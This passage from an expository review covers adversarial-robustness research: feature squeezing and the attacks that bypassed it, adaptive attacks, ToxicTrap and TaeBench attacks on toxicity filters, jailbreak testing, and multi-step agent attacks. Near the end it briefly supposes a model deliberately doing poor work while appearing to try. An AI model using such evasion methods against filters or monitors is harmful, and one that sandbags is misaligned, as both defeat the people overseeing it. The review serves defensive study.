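Ordinary accuracy barely changed, which is an improvement on the earlier trade-off. Robustness improved a great deal against A2T but much less against TextFooler. Across four attacks not used in training, two models and four datasets, the attack success rate fell in 30 of 32 cases, but often by only a point or two. Some of TextFooler's remaining successes are probably invalid, because the tests used its original version, which has loose constraints.

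Yoo and Qi also tried a variant that replaced words with ones BERT predicted would fit the sentence. Training on the resulting texts lowered ordinary accuracy in every case, by up to 3 points. They suspect that the replacements often changed the meaning, which would mean the model was trained on texts with the wrong labels.

An adversarially trained model can look much more robust when tested on stored adversarial examples than when faced with a new attack aimed at it. Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 TextFooler examples that had fooled the ordinary IMDB model, and the adversarially trained model classified 94 per cent of them correctly. But when they ran TextFooler against that model directly, the attack succeeded 66 per cent of the time.

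### Feature squeezing

The same difference decided the fate of the group's best-known defence for images. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, presented at a security conference in 2018, started from the idea that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers room to work. Their detector makes simplified copies of each image. One has fewer shades of colour, down to pure black and white for handwritten digits. Another is smoothed, so that each pixel takes the median value of its neighbourhood. For colour photographs, a third averages similar patches. The classifier then processes the original and every copy, and the detector computes

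score = max over copies x̂ of Σᵢ | g(x)ᵢ − g(x̂)ᵢ |

where g(x)ᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to class i. The score runs from 0, when the predictions agree completely, to 2, when the classifier is certain of one class for the original and of a different one for a copy. The detector flags any image above a threshold, which Xu and colleagues set so that no more than 5 per cent of the harmless images used for tuning would exceed it.

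They tested the defence on examples from eleven attacks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it detected 98.2 per cent of the successful adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 4.0 per cent of harmless images. The figures were 84.5 and 4.9 per cent for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and 85.9 and 8.3 per cent for ImageNet's larger photographs. Some attacks were harder to detect than these averages suggest. On CIFAR-10, the defence detected only 21 per cent of examples from the fast gradient sign method, one of the earliest and simplest attacks. But it needs little computation and no retraining, and it can be combined with adversarial training.

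Xu and colleagues acknowledge that none of the eleven attacks took the detector into account, and they leave robustness against adaptive attackers for further investigation. They argue that an adaptive attacker faces a much harder problem, because the altered image must fool the classifier and produce similar predictions before and after squeezing.

### Re-tests and the reply

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, had already attacked an earlier version of the detector with full knowledge of how it worked. They succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried. On average, the detector scored their altered CIFAR-10 images as less suspicious (0.168) than the originals (0.225).

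Xu and colleagues replied in the published paper. They used code shared by He and colleagues to repeat the attack on their own newer MNIST detector, which had a threshold of 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The attack's success rate fell from 100 to 68 per cent, and to 44 or 24 per cent when the attacker needed a particular wrong answer. They also objected that the attack could change pixels without limit, which often made the digit unrecognisable or obviously suspicious. When they limited each pixel's change to 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the attack almost never succeeded.

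The objection is reasonable, since an image that no longer shows the digit isn't an adversarial example. The experiment is weaker because, as they describe it, they clipped the attack's changes, whereas an attacker who knew of the limit would search within it from the start. They also suggested randomly varying the cutoff between black and white. This reduced the unlimited attack's success rate from 68 to 17 per cent, but an attack designed for three different cutoffs raised it to about 46 per cent. The reply covers only MNIST, because they lacked a suitable implementation of one of the filters for photographs.

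Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, then tested the detector at its published thresholds. They increased the strength of existing attacks rather than designing one around the detector, and this was enough for nearly 100 per cent success in most cases. One attack's success rate on MNIST rose from 0 per cent at the strength used in the feature squeezing paper to 87 per cent at the highest strength they tried.

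Sharma and Chen's successful MNIST attacks changed pixels by well over the 0.3 limit, so the earlier objection applies there too. It is harder to apply to CIFAR-10, where one attack succeeded on all 100 photographs with an average maximum pixel change of 0.07, about 18 of 255 brightness levels. Sharma and Chen describe the visible distortion as minimal. The original detection rates were therefore accurate for the attacks tested, but a poor guide to what a slightly more determined attacker could do. Xu, Evans and Qi had made much the same criticism of PDF classifiers in 2016.

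### What a fixed set of attacks can show

Warren He and colleagues concluded that researchers should test defences with strong attacks and with attackers who know the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack more strictly, as one that is designed after the defence is fully specified, uses knowledge of that defence, and is limited only by the threat model. If the defenders then change anything, they need to test the new version with a new attack. The published feature squeezing detector therefore needed its own test, because the existing attack had targeted an earlier version.

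A standard toolkit cannot supply this, however many attacks it contains. Suppose R is the true robustness of a model, meaning the share of inputs for which no valid adversarial example exists within the threat model. Let R(A) be the share that survives every attack in a set A. Then

R ≤ R(A)

because an input that survives those attacks may still fall to another. Adding attacks can lower R(A) but never raise it. The result has to be worked out input by input. If two attacks each fool half the inputs, but different halves, the model scores 50 per cent against each attack and yet no input survives both.

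The inequality also assumes that the examples are valid. If an attack changes the meaning of a text and the toolkit still counts it as a success, R(A) can fall below the true figure. In a toolkit with loose constraints and old attacks, some errors can lower R(A) while others raise it. A guarantee requires a proof that covers every allowed change, like the bounds that Chen, Wang and colleagues computed for PDF classifiers. Similar methods exist for text, but they cover only defined sets of word substitutions.

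Researchers who try to adapt their attacks to a defence often don't go far enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, although the defences' developers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated". AI agents that can write and run their own attacks may weaken that conclusion, which was based on the tools of 2020, but a fixed list of attacks still shouldn't be treated as a final test. TextAttack's components make it quicker to build a custom attack, but a person or an AI agent still has to work out where a particular defence is weak.

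Robustness testing has largely moved on from the image detectors and BERT classifiers in these studies to language models and the filters around them. TextAttack can now reword a prompt and collect a language model's answers to the reworded versions. In one example, the original prompt asks whether "This movie is great!" is positive or negative, and the model answers "positive" to all three rewordings, including "This film is great!" This measures sensitivity to wording and helps find careless errors, but it doesn't involve an attacker who reads the answers and tries again.

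## From text classifiers to language model safety

People can gain from getting abuse past a moderation filter, whereas few gain anything from making a classifier mislabel a glowing film review as negative. After Qi joined Amazon Web Services in 2022, she and her colleagues there began to study toxicity filters, which flag abusive or otherwise harmful text on social platforms and in chatbot conversations.

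This changes what counts as a successful attack. In most of the earlier work on text, any wrong label would do. Against a toxicity filter, the attacker needs a verdict of "benign" on a text that is still harmful. If F is the filter and O is the oracle, an attack that turns the text x into x′ succeeds when

F(x) ≠ benign, F(x′) = benign and O(x′) = toxic

The last condition requires only that the altered text still be toxic. The text doesn't have to keep its original meaning, so one insult may replace another.

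*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2023) introduces ToxicTrap, an attack based on the first two conditions. It swaps in synonyms and misspellings, starting with the words that most affect the filter's score. Against filters that can give a text several labels at once, such as "obscene" and "threat", the attack must remove every toxic label. ToxicTrap doesn't check the third condition. It relies on constraints to keep the text toxic, including a minimum similarity between sentences and a 10 per cent limit on words changed.

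Bespalov and colleagues used ToxicTrap to attack three of their own filters, starting only from toxic texts that the filters had correctly flagged. The attack succeeded on 99 per cent of texts against each of the two filters trained on Wikipedia discussion comments, and on 72 per cent against the one trained on tweets. It needed about 48 queries per text. On the tweets it changed 19 per cent of the words on average, nearly twice the stated limit, perhaps because one word is a large share of a short tweet.

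Retraining the tweet filter on ToxicTrap's own examples reduced the attack's success rate from 72 to 11 per cent. The paper features this result in its main text but leaves to an appendix the much weaker results for the Wikipedia filters, where success fell from 99 to 60 per cent and from 99 to 72. When Bespalov and colleagues trained the tweet filter on five other attacks instead, ToxicTrap's success rate fell to 6 per cent. They describe ToxicTrap as unseen in that test, but the five attacks, which include DeepWordBug and TextFooler, make much the same kinds of misspellings and substitutions. On unaltered tweets, this filter's average recall, the share of each class that it labels correctly, fell from 0.71 to 0.64.

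Some of the attack's successes were texts that the filter correctly let through. One variant, for example, turned a complaint about a "shitty arena tour" into a remark about a "wild" one.

### Judging harm

Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) set out to remove such cases in *TaeBench*. They ran 25 versions of existing attacks against three filters and collected 936,742 altered texts. One good example changed "imbecile" to "knucklehead", while a bad one changed the "incompetent idiots" running Seattle to "capable geeks".

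Human annotators served as the oracle for samples of these texts. Three judged whether each text was toxic, and a fourth settled any disagreement. Their definition of toxicity ranged from hate speech and threats to propaganda, and they had to apply it even where their own differed. For instance, they had to count a request for non-explicit advice about sex as toxic. In the PDF study, running a file in the sandbox could establish whether it still did harm. The correct label for a text, by contrast, depends on a written policy, so a company with a different policy would have different correct labels.

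Annotators couldn't read nearly a million texts, so Zhu and colleagues automated the filtering and had people rate 200 texts from each stage.

| Stage | Texts remaining | Toxic, by human rating | Natural, by human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All altered texts | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| After removing duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| After the grammar check | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| After removing unnatural text | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
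| After removing non-toxic text | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Only 28 per cent of the texts remained, but more than two-thirds of those removed were duplicates. Most of the original texts were toxic, so the attacks were less wasteful than they appear from the 28 per cent figure.

The final stage is more doubtful. It kept a text only if two models both classified it as toxic, and one of them, a small language model called Mistral, was right only 76 per cent of the time. People had judged only 12 per cent of the texts entering this stage non-toxic, but it discarded about a third of them (137,110). Human ratings before and after the stage imply that roughly three-quarters of the discarded texts were toxic. The stage also removed any harmful text that either model failed to detect, so TaeBench probably lacks some of the texts that toxicity filters are most likely to miss.

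The naturalness check has a similar drawback. Under its guidelines, Zhu and colleagues exclude text whose author seems to have replaced characters on purpose to disguise the meaning, because a language model can easily detect it. The Tsinghua group behind ROCKET expected real abusers to write this way. The exclusion is reasonable for testing subtle attacks, but it makes the benchmark a poorer guide to everyday abuse.

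### How the filters did

Zhu and colleagues then gave the surviving texts to four filters that the attacks had never queried. They also built a smaller set of harmless texts, altered so that a filter would flag them. The first two columns of figures show how often each filter missed toxic text, and the last two show how often it flagged harmless text.

| Filter | Missed: Wikipedia | Missed: tweets | False alarms: Wikipedia | False alarms: tweets |
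|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 36.2% | 36.1% | 81.3% | 2.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 21.7% | 36.4% | 33.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama Guard | 77.2% | 67.4% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| NeMo Guardrails, with GPT-3.5 | 8.9% | 7.3% | 60.3% | 49.6% |

Of the four filters, NeMo Guardrails missed the smallest share of toxic text, but it flagged about half or more of the harmless text. Llama Guard did the opposite. A ranking by misses alone would therefore favor a filter that flags almost everything. Llama Guard's result may be partly due to its rules, which cover hate and violence but not every insult that the annotators called toxic. The figures for harmless tweets come from only 126 texts, and all four filters are now old versions.

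No filter catches every toxic text, so some misses would have happened without any attack. Zhu and colleagues compared the altered Wikipedia comments with toxic originals and found that the alterations raised the miss rates.

They also used TaeBench to retrain two classifiers on Wikipedia comments: DistilBERT, a compact general language model, and Detoxify, one of the four filters above.

| Altered texts added to training | DistilBERT: missed | DistilBERT: false alarms | Detoxify: missed | Detoxify: false alarms |
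|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 56.4% | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| Unchecked toxic texts | 16.6% | 76.3% | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| TaeBench | 14.6% | 75.1% | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| TaeBench plus harmless texts, balanced | 16.3% | 53.0% | 22.9% | 4.0% |

Retraining made both classifiers miss far fewer altered toxic texts. The quality checks contributed little to that gain, because an equal number of unchecked texts worked almost as well. The harmless examples mattered more, since without them Detoxify's false alarms on altered text rose from 1.6 to 23 per cent. This suggests that it had partly learned to treat signs of alteration as signs of toxicity. Adding enough harmless altered texts brought the rate down to 4 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary comments changed by only one or two percentage points.

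Zhu and colleagues describe this as robustness against unseen attacks, but the training and test texts came from the same 25 attacks, run against the same stand-in filters. Testing on stored examples can overstate robustness, as Yoo and Qi had found with film reviews, and an attacker who can query the retrained toxicity filters might succeed much more often.

### Models that answer and act

Unlike a toxicity filter, which classifies text, a language model generates text that may itself be harmful. In 2025 Qi and colleagues published several papers on automated testing for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. They reported that the leading models they tested were highly vulnerable and that the test results could improve the filters used with these models.

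Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that the field became less rigorous when it moved to language models. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had also worked on the 2020 study of adaptive attacks. The older problem of fooling image classifiers was artificial, but its fixed limit on pixel changes made it precise, and researchers still failed to solve it in a decade. With jailbreaks, by contrast, the attacker can write any prompt, and people disagree about which answers are harmful.

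Testing is harder too. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, and that model makes mistakes. Automated search also works less well on text than on images, so a defence that withstands it may still fail against a patient human attacker. Companies change their models, which can make an experiment impossible to repeat. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work could bring little progress, and they want researchers to keep some problems small enough to define and measure properly.

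TaeBench supports much of the complaint about definitions and judges. Its correct labels come from a policy, and one of its automated judges is wrong roughly a quarter of the time. But it also suggests a partial remedy, since Zhu and colleagues published human ratings for each stage, and those ratings reveal the weakness of the final stage.

Qi's newest papers concern agents, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) study harm that is spread over several actions. Each tool call looks harmless on its own, and the effect of the sequence becomes clear only at the last step. A filter that examines one message at a time is therefore poorly suited to this threat, even if it judges each message accurately. Their 483 test cases succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the agents they tried. The oracle resembles the one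 from 2016, because Li and colleagues run each sequence in its environment to confirm that it works. Their proposed defence, a prompt that tells the agent to reason about the likely harm, cut attack success by up to 28.8 per cent at the first turn, but much of that advantage disappeared under adaptive attacks.

Two other papers from 2026 study problems that the researchers introduced inside a multi-agent system, with no outside attacker of the usual kind. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2026), Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues simulate groups of agents that share a limited resource. Cooperative groups lasted all 12 rounds without overusing it, while uncooperative behaviour could make a group collapse within one to seven rounds. Language models assigned to detect this behaviour caught some kinds and largely missed others. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent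 Systems* (2026), Shen, Shang and colleagues told agents how far to trust one another before a debate. On factual questions, agents told to trust each other fully were usually less accurate than agents told nothing, and under some conditions they agreed more often on wrong answers.

### Qi in public debate

Most of Qi's public work on AI risk stays close to this research. According to her CV, she helped launch more than ten features, including guardrails, for Bedrock, Amazon's service for building on generative models, while at AWS. On 14 December 2024 she gave a keynote at a NeurIPS workshop on building multimodal models responsibly. The programme lists the talk as *TextAttack for Improving Toxicity Detectors' Adversarial Robustness*, while her CV gives it a broader title about robust language systems and better content moderation. Her homepage lists a spring 2024 graduate seminar called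 "Generative AI - Risks and Benefits". A year later she taught "Generative AI - Overview" to master's students and senior undergraduates.

Qi is also one of many co-authors of *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), by Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, which summarises a workshop that Google, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford organised. The report addresses the gap between what regulators want and what engineers can deliver. The participants discussed how to write rules that don't hold back technical progress, and how to develop technology that can meet those rules. They thought the models' abilities were advancing faster than the safety measures. Because the report presents a workshop's findings, it is weak evidence of what any one co-author thinks.

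Qi's CV and homepage contain no statement about AI alignment or existential risk. The CV does list a 2025 preprint on preference optimisation, a way of training models to give the answers people prefer. Many companies call this alignment, but working on it doesn't imply a view about existential risk.

Qi has a personal link to the AI safety community, the researchers concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, through Eli Lifland. He was Qi's undergraduate thesis student in 2019–2020 and a co-author of TextAttack. He later turned to forecasting and co-wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI development accelerates rapidly and may end in disaster. His papers with Qi are about attacks on text classifiers and contain no such forecasts.

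### Attackers and the model's own aims

Qi's group and AI safety researchers both search for inputs that make a model fail. In most of Qi's work, the attacker is a person outside the system, while much AI safety research is about a model that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, even when nobody is attacking it.

Suppose, for example, that a model has learned to do poor work on certain tasks while appearing to try. The definition of an adversarial example hardly applies, because nobody has altered an input and there is therefore no original text to compare and no attacker's change to detect. A single poor answer might be an ordinary mistake. Matched tasks that differ only in whatever triggers the poor work could help distinguish this behaviour from a lack of ability, but a test that stops at the first successful attack would not make that comparison.

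Alignment researcher Paul Christiano's definition of alignment supports treating robustness and alignment as separate problems. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. On that view, a toxicity filter that passes a misspelled threat has made a mistake, and making the filter more robust doesn't show what a more capable model is trying to do.

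Dawn Song, a computer scientist from security research, argued for robustness to an AI safety audience in *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings* (Song, 2023). She urged them to plan for attackers when developing and deploying machine learning, because the history of cybersecurity suggests that attackers will follow the technology wherever it goes. Even an aligned model could do serious harm if an attacker can manipulate it.

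That argument makes robustness important for safety but not part of alignment. Adam Gleave and Euan McLean (2023), of the research organisation FAR.AI, draw a closer connection in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Many alignment methods use one model to judge another, for instance by scoring its answers during training. If the judge has weaknesses, training can push the other model towards answers that exploit them, even without a human attacker, much as the 2016 search found PDFs that the classifier scored as harmless.

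Gleave and McLean's argument is compatible with Christiano's definition, because a method for giving a model good motives may depend on a robust judge. The argument also implies that Qi's work is most useful to alignment researchers for testing the models that act as judges.
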